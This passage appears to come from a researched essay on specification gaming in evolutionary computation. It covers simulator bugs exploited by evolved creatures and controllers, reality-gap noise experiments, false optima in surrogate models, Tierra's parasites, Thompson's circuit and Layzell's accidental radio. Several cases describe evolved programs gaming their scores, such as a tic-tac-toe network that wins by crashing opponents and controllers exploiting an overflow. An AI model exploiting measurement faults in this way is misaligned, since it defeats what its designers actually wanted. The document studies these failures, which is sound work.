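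A bug in the collision code threw Sims's jumping creatures into the air when they knocked the corners of two body parts together in a certain way. After Sims repaired this bug and another fault, the creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. He warned in his 1994 paper that evolving creatures would inevitably exploit any leak of energy in a simulator, even one caused by rounding.

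Nick Cheney and colleagues had similar trouble with soft robots, whose simulated bodies consisted of cells. To save computing time, their simulator used a rule of thumb that treated robots with more cells as less stable and gave them shorter time steps. Robots then evolved to have only a few cells, which gave them long steps. During a long step, a robot's lowest cells could sink into the floor before the program detected a collision. The program then pushed them out with an upward force, and the robot vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground.

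A cell moving downwards at speed v can sink as far as vh into the ground in one time step of length h. If the program pushes back like a spring, the energy it supplies is proportional to the square of the depth, so a step ten times as long can supply 100 times as much energy. Cheney's team increased the damping at the ground, set a minimum size for the robots and adjusted the calculation of the time step. Before these changes, each robot's body determined how accurate its own simulation was, so selection could make the simulation less accurate.

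### An aircraft that stopped without any force

In 1997 Robert Feldt, at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, began evolving control software for a system that stops landing aircraft. *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) describes the system on a runway, although Lehman and colleagues place it on an aircraft carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums of tape, and a program sets the brake pressure on the drums, revising it every 10 metres. The program must stop the aircraft within 335 metres without subjecting the pilot to more than 2.8 times the force of gravity, putting more than 360 kilonewtons of force on the cable or overloading the aircraft's structure. Programs received penalties for failing any of these requirements, so a perfect program would score zero.

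Feldt expected a good controller to take many generations to evolve. According to Lehman and colleagues, nearly perfect ones appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. Feldt could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. The controllers were braking so hard that the force on the hook became too large for the computer to store, and the stored number rolled over to zero, as a four-digit counter does after 9,999. The simulator therefore recorded no stress on the aircraft, cable or pilot. Lehman and colleagues head the story "Floating-Point Overflow", but it may simplify what went wrong, because standard floating-point numbers become infinite when they overflow, while whole numbers roll over on many computers.

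Such a landing is physically impossible. The most energetic aircraft in the requirements has 88.1 million joules of kinetic energy, and stopping it within 335 metres takes an average force of at least 263 kN. The simulator must have slowed the aircraft in one calculation while recording no force in another. The requirements were sensible, and a trial on a real runway would have exposed the fault immediately and probably destroyed an aircraft.

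In the 1998 paper, Feldt wanted to evolve many different programs for the same job, so that a majority vote among three of them could mask one program's mistakes. He pointed out that the environment used to evaluate them had to be free of errors, because it was "a single point of failure". If a fault in the simulator rewarded excessive braking, all three programs might evolve to brake too hard, and the vote would not mask the mistake.

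### How much noise?

Roboticists worried more about the many small differences between a simulated robot and a real one than about such dramatic errors. In 1992, Rodney Brooks of MIT warned of "a real danger (in fact, a near certainty)" that programs which worked well on simulated robots would fail completely on real ones. He thought real-world dynamics were very hard to simulate. Real sensors gave at best a fuzzy approximation of what they were supposed to measure, and often something completely different.

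Three years later, in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested whether a carefully built simulator could avoid this. They measured how the sensors and wheels of a Khepera robot responded, and fitted equations to the results. They then evolved neural networks in three versions of the simulator: one with no random noise, one with as much as they had measured on the real robot, and one with twice that amount.

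The networks had to perform one of two tasks. In the first, the robot had to cover as much ground as possible in a small arena without hitting the walls or four cardboard cylinders. To score this task, Jakobi and colleagues adapted Floreano and Mondada's formula but dropped the factor for distance from obstacles, because they reasoned that a robot could not drive fast and straight in such a cluttered arena without avoiding things. In the second task, the robot had to approach a desk lamp, and it scored higher the closer it stayed to the lamp throughout the trial.

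They ran evolution five times for each task and noise level, 30 runs in all, and put the resulting networks on the real robot. They gave each network a mark out of 10 for how well it behaved in simulation, and another for how closely its real behaviour matched its simulated behaviour. The averages were:

| Noise in the simulator | Avoiding obstacles: quality | Avoiding obstacles: match | Seeking light: quality | Seeking light: match |
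|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Double | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

Realistic noise gave the best match on both tasks. The marks were subjective, and with five runs in each group, one odd network could noticeably shift an average. But every network behaved at least somewhat as it had in simulation, so the complete failure that Brooks thought nearly certain did not happen with this robot. Jakobi and colleagues suggest that Brooks had rather different robots in mind, and acknowledge that the Khepera was probably much easier to simulate than many others.

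One network that evolved without noise steered the simulated robot round the arena forever by always turning through exactly 90 degrees. The real robot's turns were never exact, so it drifted off this route. It then hit things because the network did not use the sensors on one side. The network's high score had depended on the simulated world being perfectly repeatable.

Adding too much noise to hide a simulator's faults also created a loophole, because it gave the search another unrealistic feature to use. One network used two light sensors, each driving the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp directly, both sensors were only just lit, and neither signal was strong enough to move it forward. In the simulator with double noise, random fluctuations occasionally pushed both signals over the threshold together, which drove the robot forward. The real robot had less noise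 and mostly jittered on the spot, sometimes backing into the rear wall.

### Minimal simulations

Maja Matarić and Dave Cliff argued in 1996 that evolving controllers in simulation would become impractical as robots grew more complicated, because accurate simulators would run too slowly or take too long to build. Evolution on real robots was also slow. Floreano and Mondada's experiment on a Khepera took 39 minutes a generation, or 65 hours for 100 generations.

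Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, proposed that a simulator could be crude as long as controllers could not benefit from its faults. He divided a simulation into two parts. The "base set" contains the interactions between robot and world that the task requires, such as how the wheels respond to commands. Everything else that the programmer has to include to make the simulation run is an "implementation aspect", with no reliable counterpart in reality. The method has three steps:

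1. Choose a base set that is sufficient for the behaviour, and build a simulation that includes it.
2. Vary every implementation aspect at random from trial to trial, by enough that no controller can score well consistently while relying on it.
3. Vary the base set slightly from trial to trial too, so that controllers have to tolerate the simulator's inaccuracies.

The variation has to occur between trials, because a network can come to depend on noise that is present in every trial. The light-seeking network, for example, could depend on the extra noise because it was always there.

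Varying a false feature of the simulator between trials removes the loophole only if the feature is absent often enough. Suppose one controller scores 150 when the feature is present and 50 when it is absent, while another scores 120 either way. If the feature appears in half the trials, the first controller averages 100 and loses to the second. If it appears in 80% of them, the first averages 130, so the controller that relies on the false feature still wins.

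Jakobi tried the method on a Khepera robot in a T-shaped maze. The robot passed a light on one side of the first corridor and had to turn towards that side at the junction. His simulator contained no T-junction. The simulated robot travelled down one straight corridor and then suddenly appeared in the middle of another, facing its wall. To the robot's short-range sensors, this was almost the same as a real junction, except that the simulation had a solid wall behind the robot where the real maze had an opening. Jakobi therefore made the sensor readings from that stretch of wall high in some trials, low in others and random in the rest. He also varied the width of the corridors, the lengths of the first corridor and its lit section, and the robot's starting angle. For the third step, he varied how the wheels and sensors responded.

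The simulator took about 300 lines of code. It ran trials in roughly four hours that would have taken a real robot more than 17 months. Jakobi put a typical evolved network on the real Khepera and ran it 20 times in each of three corridor widths. The robot turned the correct way in all 60 trials. The narrowest real corridor was 11 cm wide, although the simulated ones were never narrower than 13 cm.

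In Jakobi's second, harder test, a robot with a camera, which hung from an overhead frame, had to approach a white triangle and not a white square while lamps flickered overhead at different rates. Earlier controllers, evolved on the real machine, were about 80% reliable under constrained lighting and failed completely under the flickering lamps. Jakobi recorded only that, on a brightness scale from 0 to 15, points on the black walls read between 0 and 13 and those on the shapes read 14 or 15, and he didn't try to model the lamps. Within those ranges, the simulated readings varied with time in some trials, with the direction of the camera in others, and stayed constant in the rest. Points on the floor or ceiling could have any value. The evolved controller reached the triangle in 98 of 100 real trials with the triangle on the right and 97 of 100 with it on the left.

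These results are impressive, but they come from one controller per robot, and Jakobi did not evolve controllers in the same simulators without the random variation for comparison. The variation also made evolution harder. On the triangle task, the networks and evolutionary algorithm from the earlier experiments failed run after run, and Jakobi had to replace them. He warned that too much variation would prevent good controllers from evolving.

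A designer using this method still has to list the features that a controller must not rely on, and Jakobi admitted that these can be "subtle and hard to spot". But the designer doesn't need to know the correct value of a feature to vary it. The approach also rules out useful tricks that depend on real physics outside the base set, such as those in Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit.

### False optima

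Engineers had a related problem when even the simulator was too slow. Jin (2005), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation*, reports that one three-dimensional airflow simulation could take over ten hours on a high-performance computer. At ten hours each, 30,000 evaluations would take 34 years. Researchers therefore fitted a faster approximate model, such as a polynomial or a neural network, to designs they had already simulated, and used its predictions as scores in the search. Since the airflow simulation was already a substitute for a wind tunnel, these scores added a second layer of approximation.

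An approximate model can have a false optimum, a point that is best in the model but not in the original function. In an invented example, an engineer simulates turbine blades 1, 2 and 3 mm thick and finds energy losses of 4, 2 and 1. A parabola through these three points has its minimum at 3.5 mm, where it predicts a loss of about 0.9. If blades thicker than 3.2 mm block the airflow and have a loss of 5, a search that uses the parabola will settle on a design worse than all three that were simulated.

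Jin, Olhofer and Sendhoff (2002) studied this on two benchmark problems and found that an evolutionary search converged on the wrong answer if the approximate model had false optima. Jin and Branke (2005) explain that the error of such a model is systematic, so it does not average out as random noise does. Scoring the same design repeatedly would therefore not have helped. For example, the parabola gives 0.9 for the 3.5 mm blade every time.

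The remedy, which Jin and colleagues called evolution control, was to compute some of the scores with the original function. A program can check some of the candidates in every generation or all the candidates in some generations. In the first case, it can choose candidates at random or take those that the model ranks highest. The highest-ranked candidates are the most likely to have scores inflated by the model's errors, and they would do the most damage if they reproduced.

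*Approximate fitness functions*, a patent application by Jin and Sendhoff (2002), describes a procedure for checking whole generations. The search runs in cycles, and the original function scores the last generation in each cycle. The program compares these true scores with the model's predictions, retrains the model on the new data and sets how often to use the original function in the next cycle. If the model was badly wrong, the checks become more frequent, so the program might score one generation with the model before each check instead of two. The model mainly needs to be accurate near the current population, since a model that was accurate everywhere would take too much computation. In the example, the first check would reveal the true loss of the 3.5 mm blade, and the retrained model would no longer give it a good score.

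The patent application describes an earlier scheme that checked only the fittest candidate, once every 50 generations, and added the result to the training data. The model still misled the search when the original problem was complex. Jin and Sendhoff state that their framework can "guarantee" correct convergence, which seems too strong, because a search can always go wrong between checks. Researchers continued to compare ways of choosing which candidates to check, and Gräning, Jin and Sendhoff (2005) tested four of them on three standard functions in *Efficient Evolutionary Optimization Using Individual-based Evolution Control and Neural Networks*.

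All these methods require an original function that a program can call when necessary. Jin also describes work on art and music in which a person was the original judge. People tire quickly, so researchers trained a model to predict the person's opinions, and in some of this work the search then used only the model. Nobody would then notice that a design exploited the model's errors until they looked at or listened to it.

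### Exploits as free tests

Lehman and colleagues take a more positive version of this view, arguing that exploits are useful tests of a simulator because they reveal hidden faults that would otherwise remain liabilities. For example, the developers of NERO, a 2005 video game in which players train evolving robots, found that the robots had learned to wiggle up vertical walls. This exposed a little-known bug in the game engine, which the developers had to work around.

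An exploit can even reveal a bug that makes the task harder. In 1996 David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen evolved neural networks to move a simulated robot arm to a target, using a simulator they had just modified. Evolution took five times as long as before. When they watched the arm, they found that their changes had disabled its main motor. The arm was reaching distant targets by turning its elbow slowly away and whipping it back, which swung the whole robot round.

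In *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, Feldt (1999) turned this into a method. He proposed that developers evolve many programs before writing their own, to learn where a problem is difficult and what its requirements leave out. He evolved 400 controllers for the aircraft system, ran each through 10,000 simulated landings and mapped the masses and speeds at which they failed.

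The requirements limited the force on the aircraft's hook only for particular combinations of mass and speed, and some failures formed separate clusters just below these points. Feldt suggested asking the client whether the limit should instead be a function of mass and speed. None of the 400 programs overloaded the cable, so a cheaper cable might do. Some programs were gentler on pilots of light, fast aircraft but more likely to let heavy aircraft overrun, while others did the opposite. The client would have to say which mattered more, or whether light aircraft would ever arrive that fast.

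These findings concern the requirements as much as the simulator, and to resolve the third, the client must settle a priority that nobody had stated. Feldt acknowledged that developers rarely have a simulator so early in a project, and that building one might cost more than the knowledge is worth. He also noted that evolved programs might fail for reasons that would not affect human programmers. His controllers, for instance, had no memory to store earlier readings. Feldt (2002) later developed an interactive workbench for software developers, and Lehman and colleagues credit his work as an early influence on search-based software engineering, which applies search algorithms to problems in software development.

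Evolution is a biased test of a simulator, though, because it draws attention to faults that raise scores. If a fault makes a good design score badly, selection discards the design and usually nobody notices. Moriarty and Miikkulainen noticed their disabled motor only because they knew how long evolution had taken before. Even a fault that raises scores can be missed if nobody finds the result suspicious. Feldt investigated because his controllers were nearly perfect almost immediately, and he might have missed a fault that made them look only 5% better.

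### Winning by crashing the opponent

A 1997 tournament raises the question of how far faults in the world differ from faults in the goal. Miikkulainen's graduate class on artificial intelligence at the University of Texas at Austin ended with a contest in five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. Most students entered conventional search programs, but one entry was an evolved neural network. It encoded its moves with an exponential function, so it could specify both near and very distant squares. For example, e to the power 14 is about 1.2 million.

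The network evolved to make an extremely distant move right away, which won it many games. Its opponents expanded their stored boards to include the new square, ran out of memory and crashed, forfeiting the match. A board a million squares on each side has a trillion squares, far more than a computer of the time could hold. A program that stored only a list of the occupied squares would have needed a few bytes, and the distant move would have wasted a turn.

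Lehman and colleagues class the tic-tac-toe player with the simulator bugs, which is defensible because the opponents were part of the network's environment and fixing their fault would have closed the loophole without any change to the scoring. But the opponents were not a simulation of anything. Feldt's overbraking controllers would have failed on a real runway, whereas the tic-tac-toe player worked in the real tournament. If its author wanted to win the tournament, the player did what was asked, and the other students were responsible for the bugs. But counting a forfeit as a win was a fault in the measure if the author wanted a program that was good at five-in-a-row.

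One way to separate the two kinds of fault is to correct the simulated world until it matches what it represents, without changing the scoring rule, and see whether the exploit still works. Sims's twitching swimmers, Cheney's vibrating robots and Feldt's controllers would all lose their high scores. Sims's towers would keep theirs, because real towers fall over too. The test is inconclusive for the carbon atoms that ended up at a single point, because the physicists' model of the forces was also the fitness function. Correcting the model would also have changed the score, which helps explain why each side could blame the other.

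When the test applies, it gives the simulator view a practical advantage. Jakobi and colleagues could measure a Khepera robot's sensors and compare the readings with their simulator's equations, but a designer who suspects that a goal is wrong has nothing similar to measure.

Some simulated worlds, such as video games, have no original to compare them with. After 2015, a University of Freiburg team evolved a player for the Atari game Q*bert and found that a sequence of moves on the first level stopped the game from advancing. The platforms blinked and the score kept rising, which raised the best score by a learning program from around 24,000 to nearly a million. The game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, had not known about the bug. But the bug was part of the game in which the team had asked for the highest score.

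## The view that a loophole is a sign of creativity

People who blamed the designer, the rules or the simulator for a loophole agreed that something needed fixing. Researchers in artificial life were less sure. Many of them ran evolution hoping to see something they hadn't planned, so a search that found an unexpected way to score well, or merely to survive, gave them part of what they wanted. They called such results creative, and some were remarkable, but they used much the same words whether or not a result met the goal.

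### Life as it could be

Artificial life became a field after a workshop that Christopher Langton organised in September 1987. Dorin and Stepney (2024) recall in *What Is Artificial Life Today, and Where Should It Go?* that Langton defined it as the study of "life as it could be". All known life shares one chemistry and one line of descent, so biologists can't tell which of its features are essential to life and which are accidents of Earth's history. In *Artificial Life*, Langton therefore proposed making more examples of life, mostly in computers.

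A researcher with this aim cannot specify the result in advance, because biologists would learn little about other possible kinds of life from a program that produced only what its author had pictured. Langton thought artificial intelligence had concentrated on producing solutions, whereas artificial life was concerned with a system's continuing behaviour rather than its final state. One theme of the workshop was that even the fitness function ought to emerge from the simulated world. The preface to the proceedings, quoted in *An Artificial Life Anthology* (2026), lists "emergent rather than prespecified behavior" among the ideas that participants took from the workshop.

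Langton also had a theoretical reason to expect surprises. Alan Turing had proved that no procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, and later work extended this to every non-trivial property of a program's future behaviour. Langton concluded that for some machines "there is no recourse but to run them". These results apply to programs in general, and a particular program may still be predictable. For example, people can tell without running a simulation that a tall, narrow tower may fall over.

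One exhibit at the workshop was Peter Broadwell's simulated aquarium, in which two kinds of fish ate each other, grew, bred and died. The population usually settled at about half a dozen adults. At a computer graphics show, visitors changed the settings and left it running overnight, and in the morning Broadwell found sixty tiny fish of one kind swimming in circles like a school, a behavior he had not programmed. At the workshop this was a good story about evolution, though it would have been a failure if he had been trying to keep the aquarium balanced.

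### How a parasite borrows its neighbour's code

Tom Ray took the idea furthest with Tierra. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), he called simulations with predefined genes and fitness functions "dead ended, not alive". He wanted creatures that copied themselves. If the simulator copied them, its author would also have to decide which creatures deserved to be copied, and Ray thought that such artificial selection could never be as creative as natural selection. He expected freely evolving creatures to find ways of exploiting each other that no person would think of.

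Each creature in Tierra is a short program with its own simulated processor, and all of them share a memory of 60,000 instructions. Ray wrote the first creature, which is 80 instructions long. It locates its own beginning and end, subtracts to find its length, reserves a block of memory for its offspring and calls a routine that copies the code one instruction at a time. The offspring then gets its own processor. Once the memory is about 80% full, the operating system starts killing creatures, generally the older ones and those that make errors. Random changes to the stored code and copying mistakes produce variation.

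Two features of this world made parasites possible. A creature can write only in its own memory, but it can read and run any creature's code. Creatures also find pieces of code by pattern rather than by address. Strings built from two do-nothing instructions, which Ray wrote as 0 and 1, label the parts of a program. The copying routine has the label 1100. To call it, a creature gives the complementary pattern, 0011, and the system searches in both directions for the nearest 1100, usually within a limit of 200 to 400 instructions.

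Ray traced how a single mutation can then produce a parasite:

1. One bit changes in the label of a creature's copying routine, so that 1100 becomes 1110. This is also the label that marks the end of a creature.
2. The mutant measures itself, reaches the false end marker and calculates a length of 45 instructions instead of 80.
3. Its offspring therefore receives only the first 45 instructions, which don't include the copying routine.
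4. When the offspring calls that routine, the system finds no 1100 inside it and carries on searching into the neighbours' memory.
5. The offspring's processor runs a neighbour's copying routine on the offspring's own code, and then returns.

The parasite does not harm the host directly, because it runs the host's code without changing it. But the parasite has to copy only 45 instructions to reproduce, and it competes with the host for memory. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run, which took Ray's laptop less than an hour.

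Some creatures then evolved resistance. A parasite that Ray placed between two creatures of a certain 79-instruction type bred a little and soon died out, although it could live alongside the original 80-instruction creature indefinitely. Other parasites evolved that could overcome the resistance.

Hyper-parasites exploited the parasites in turn. A parasite calls its host's copying routine, which normally returns control when the copying is done. A hyper-parasite's routine instead jumps elsewhere in its own code and replaces the location and length in the parasite's processor with its own. From then on, the parasite's processor makes copies of the hyper-parasite. Ray (1996) describes one that produced two offspring at once, using its own processor and a stolen one. Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction. Next came creatures that could reproduce only in groups, and then cheats that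 preyed on the groups. "They kept coming up with ways to exploit each other," Ray told the University of Delaware magazine, Messenger.

The operator of a commercial shared computer would have treated the first parasite as a security fault and stopped programs from running each other's code. If Ray had done the same, he would have lost the parasites, the resistance and the hyper-parasites. He was also careful about what he was breeding. He built Tierra as a simulated computer, where the programs were only data, partly because programs evolving in real machine code might turn into viruses that were hard to eradicate.

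Tierra's inventiveness did have limits. Later researchers found that it and similar systems struggled to keep producing anything new.

### A test that admits both

By the late 1990s some people in the field worried that their colleagues were too easily impressed. Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, compared two people whose programs do something unexpected. A programmer at a bank sighs and prepares to work late with the debugger. An artificial life researcher may solemnly record "emergent behavior" and move on, without always finding out what caused it. They proposed in 1999 that a behaviour should count as emergent only if it meets three conditions:

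- **Design:** the designer constructs the system by describing "local elementary interactions between components" in a language, L1.
- **Observation:** the observer is fully aware of the design, but uses a language, L2, to describe the global behaviour and properties of the running system over a period of time.
- **Surprise:** L1 and L2 are distinct, and the causal link between the interactions programmed in L1 and the behaviour observed in L2 is "non-obvious to the observer", who is therefore surprised.

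The designer and the observer can be the same person. Since people are easy to surprise, Ronald and colleagues ask how hard it is to get from the designer's description to the observer's, and so how long the surprise lasts. Simulated wasps that build elaborate nests from a table of local rules pass the test. A robot that follows walls because it both seeks walls and avoids obstacles fails, since anyone who knows the two rules can work out that it will follow walls.

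The test does not separate the creatures Sims accepted from those that exploited errors in his simulator. The design language for all of them consists of blocks, joints, small networks and the simulator's equations. An observer could say that one of the accepted crawlers "moves like an inchworm" and that one of the swimmers that drew free energy from the simulator's errors "twitches and shoots forward". Both descriptions belong to the second language, the observer's, and someone who knew the whole program could still have trouble explaining either behaviour. Both creatures therefore pass, and the swimmer may pass more easily because explaining its movement requires some knowledge of numerical methods.

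None of the three conditions concerns what the designer wanted. This isn't a fault in the test, since Ronald and colleagues weren't trying to judge whether results were useful, but it means that researchers can't use a certificate of emergence to tell an invention from a loophole. They suggest a variation in which researchers write down their expectations before the run, which might help because it would be hard to do that without noting what the run was for.

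### The circuit that used unconnected cells

Two experiments on electronic hardware, with quite different outcomes, are among the most quoted examples of evolution's inventiveness. Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, ran the first on a reconfigurable chip with 64 × 64 cells. A string of bits determines what each cell computes and which neighbours it connects to. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of the chip, described by 1,800 bits, and tested every candidate on the real chip.

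The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one, ideally by giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock or a few external components would make this easy, but Thompson allowed neither. Each cell reacts within about five nanoseconds, while one cycle of the 1 kHz tone lasts 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task couldn't be done.

Each candidate heard five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. Its score was

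fitness = (1/10) × |k₁S₁ − k₂S₁₀|

where S₁ is the output voltage added up over the five 1 kHz bursts, and S₁₀ is the same for the 10 kHz bursts. The score therefore rewards a large difference between the average outputs, in either direction. Thompson chose the constants k₁ and k₂ so that a circuit that simply passed its input through to its output would score zero. When he had set both to 1, small errors in the measurement gave these useless circuits a score that the search could not get past. He had found a loophole in his own measure and closed it.

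With 50 candidates in each generation, the circuit became perfect by about generation 4,100, and the experiment took two to three weeks. Thompson then fixed cells at constant values to find out which ones mattered, and only 32 did. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet fixing them made the circuit worse, in one case much worse. Thompson suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling. Conventional designers avoid such effects because they are hard to predict.

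The circuit was also sensitive to temperature and to its position on the chip. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10 °C in which the population had evolved. When Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the output for one of the tones began to flicker. Moving the best design to another part of the same chip lowered its score by about 7%. Another member of the population was almost perfect there, however, and another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance. Thompson did not try a second chip, but he acknowledged that the design might rely on peculiarities of the first.

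This would have been a reward loophole for a manufacturer who wanted to sell thousands of tone detectors, because the score didn't measure performance on other chips or at other temperatures. It was not one for an experimenter who wanted to know whether evolution could solve the task on that particular chip.

### The oscillator that was a radio

The second experiment did produce a loophole. Paul Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a steady signal of its own, from ten transistors and a board of programmable switches. The target was 25 kHz. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, give the score for a circuit whose frequency was above 60 Hz as

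fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency over 20 samples, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies in those samples, and k is a constant. The ratio rewards a steady frequency, and the last factor is largest when f equals the target. At 60 Hz or below, the score was just a.

Because of the bootstrap problem, Layzell rewarded any strong output, even noise, to give evolution a place to start. Transistors oscillate only under precise conditions, and his preliminary runs confirmed that a random circuit is very unlikely to meet them.

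Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1% of the target frequency. But some other circuits scored highly without oscillating stably, because they were amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory. Tracks on the circuit board acted as the aerial, and the signals held steady enough over the two milliseconds of sampling to look like a good oscillation. A circuit that generated no oscillation but picked up a signal averaging 24 kHz and varying by 5% would earn 0.95 × 24/25, or about 91%, of the largest possible reward for frequency.

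Bird and Layzell report that these circuits failed at their stated goal, but present the result as a different kind of success because the circuits had acquired a radio-wave sensor that nobody had designed or asked for. They compare this with the bones of the mammalian middle ear, which were once part of the jaw and, before that, of the gills. They considered this only the second case of an artificial device constructing its own sensor in this way.

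The first was a set of electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution, which the cyberneticist Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. Metal threads grew between the electrodes, and Pask rewarded useful behaviour with more current, which allowed more growth. In about half a day he trained the device to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one. The comparison is fair in terms of mechanism, since neither designer specified how the sensor should work. However, Pask wanted an ear and rewarded the device for behaving like one, while Layzell wanted an oscillator.

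The distinction was easy to lose in retelling. In a 2002 post titled *An experiment in self-evolving circuits spontaneously invented the radio*, Boing Boing wondered how the circuit had "figured out" that part of the board would work as an aerial. The headline did not mention that the experiment had been meant to produce something else.

### Surprise as a mark of merit

Researchers also began to ask whether such results deserved to be called creative. In *Is evolution creative?*, Bentley (1999) argued that evolution can show some properties of creativity. He thought it much harder to say whether evolution is truly creative, because that depends on the definition, and he ended with four worldviews instead of one answer. At the same symposium, Taylor looked for creativity in open-ended systems such as Tierra in *Creativity in Evolution*. He argued that the designers of these systems had to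 consider both the individuals and how they interact with each other and their surroundings.

Lehman and colleagues later adopted what they call the standard definition of creativity, which requires a result to be original and effective. They add that evolution has no foresight or intentions, so the definition concerns only the product. Thompson's circuit fits this definition well. Whether the radio does depends on the purpose it is judged by, since it scored well and received radio signals but did not work as an oscillator. Anyone who applies the definition to a loophole therefore has to choose a purpose first, and the loophole looks least creative when judged by the designer's own purpose.

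Prizes brought inventiveness more public recognition. The field's main conference began giving cash awards in 2004 for published results that were "human-competitive", according to the Humies' *Human-Competitive Awards 2004* page. GECCO's *Call for Entries for $10,000 Human-Competitive Awards in Genetic and Evolutionary Computation* (2004), which announced the following year's awards, described evolutionary methods as often matching the work of "creative and inventive humans". The Humies (2025) call for entries uses nearly the same words.

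Comparison with human work is a stricter standard than surprise, but it still depends on the measure used. The Laval team's 20-metre lens, entered in the 2007 contest, was human-competitive by the stated measure, although nobody would have built it.

### Dropping the objective

Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, argued that rewarding progress towards a goal can prevent a search from reaching it, because the necessary intermediate steps may score badly. Their method, novelty search, instead rewards candidates only for behaving differently from earlier ones.

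The program keeps an archive of past behaviours that were unusual when they appeared. It scores each new candidate x by

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

where μ₁ to μₖ are the k most similar behaviours in the archive and the current population, and dist measures how much two behaviours differ. The researcher has to decide what counts as a behaviour. For robots in a simulated maze, they used only the place where the robot finished.

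Suppose 50 robots have already finished in a dead end close to the goal. If robots are scored by their distance from the goal, the next one to finish there scores well. Under novelty search, it scores almost nothing, while a robot that finishes in an unvisited corner far from the goal scores highly and is selected to reproduce.

In a later round of maze experiments they ran each method 40 times on two mazes. On the easier one, the distance score and novelty search both succeeded every time, but novelty search needed about a third as many trials on average (18,274 against 56,334). On the harder one, where several dead ends led towards the goal, the results were:

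| Method | Successful runs out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Distance from the goal | 3 |
| Random selection | 4 |
| Novelty search | 39 |

The search even solved the harder maze when the program could tell only which quarter of it a robot had finished in.

This is strong evidence that rewarding apparent progress can be worse than useless. But the harder maze was a deceptive landscape, not a loophole, because the distance formula correctly ranked a robot at the goal first. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the results of loopholes are worth having. The goal also remained part of the experiment, since the program still checked whether each robot had reached it and used that to decide when to stop.

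Novelty search could also have a loophole. When the researchers removed two outer walls from the harder maze, robots could wander off into empty space and finish somewhere new each time without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, and search using the distance score succeeded in 2.

Novelty search suggests a different way to treat an exploit. If a population of walking robots is scored on distance, the robot that falls the farthest may take over, as Sims's towers did. Novelty search rewards the first few ways of falling and stores them in an archive. Later robots then have to do something else to score, which might include staying upright. A later paper, *Surprise Search Beyond Objectives and Novelty*, tested surprise itself as the reward on two maze tasks.

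### One freedom, two kinds of result

Much of this work rests on the argument that exploits and inventions have the same source. A search can find something nobody planned only if the designer hasn't ruled it out. Designers can't list the inventions in advance, or they wouldn't need to search for them, and they can't list all the exploits either. The search follows the score and has no information about which unplanned results people will like. Any restriction broad enough to exclude unknown exploits is therefore likely to exclude some unknown inventions too.

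Bird and Layzell argue that constraining the evolution of circuits would make them easier to understand but would give up the advantages of unconventional design, including new sensors. Thompson's circuit supports this view, since conventional design rules would have forbidden the features that made it work.

Layzell's scoring formula may be the best evidence, because its reward for raw output strength led to both the oscillators and the radios. Half the runs succeeded, and some of the other circuits scored well by acting as radios. Without that reward, evolution had little chance of getting started and would probably have produced no oscillators.

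All this shows that broad restrictions imposed in advance can rule out useful solutions. A repair made after somebody has seen the exploit can be narrower. Sims's settling period closed one loophole and still left his creatures free to evolve several ways of moving. Layzell could presumably have moved the computers out of the room, or checked the high scorers' output over a longer period, without restricting the transistors any further.

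Thompson proposed a compromise. He wanted to test every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. Evolution could still use any physical effect, but a circuit that relied on one chip's peculiarities would do badly on the others. He couldn't guarantee success, because no set of tests covers every condition. The plan would have removed a dependence he disliked without prescribing how circuits should be designed or requiring him to know which peculiarities mattered.

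### Whose surprise?

The first objection to treating surprise as a merit is that surprise depends on the observer, as Ronald and colleagues accept. They write that the flocking of Craig Reynolds's simulated birds was a clear case of emergence in 1987, but that the same flocking could fail their test twelve years later because computer graphics had made the technique familiar. Experts may also disagree at any one time. Luc Steels, who described the wall-following robot, considered its behaviour emergent, but Ronald and colleagues did not.

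The radio example has the same difficulty. Engineers who work with sensitive amplifiers know that an unshielded one can pick up interference from nearby equipment, so they might have found the circuit annoying but not surprising. Ronald and colleagues quote the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who asked whether this kind of surprise comes from "a shortcoming of the analysis". If it does, observers call the search creative partly because they didn't know enough to predict its result.

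In reply, Ronald and Sipper (2001) repeat that the useful question is how hard the surprise is to dispel, which at least rules out results that anyone could explain after a moment's thought. Lehman and colleagues warn about hindsight bias, people's tendency to overestimate how predictable something was once they know it happened. This applies to a reader who finds the radio obvious, because that reader has already read the explanation. Both points help show that the surprise was genuine, but neither makes the result more useful.

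The more damaging objection is that people can call a result creative whether or not anyone wanted it. Thompson's circuit did its job and the radio didn't, but both became famous for using physics that an engineer would have ignored. A reader who knows only that evolution did something astonishing with a circuit cannot tell whether the circuit did what its designer wanted. Anyone who calls a result a loophole has to say what the designer wanted.

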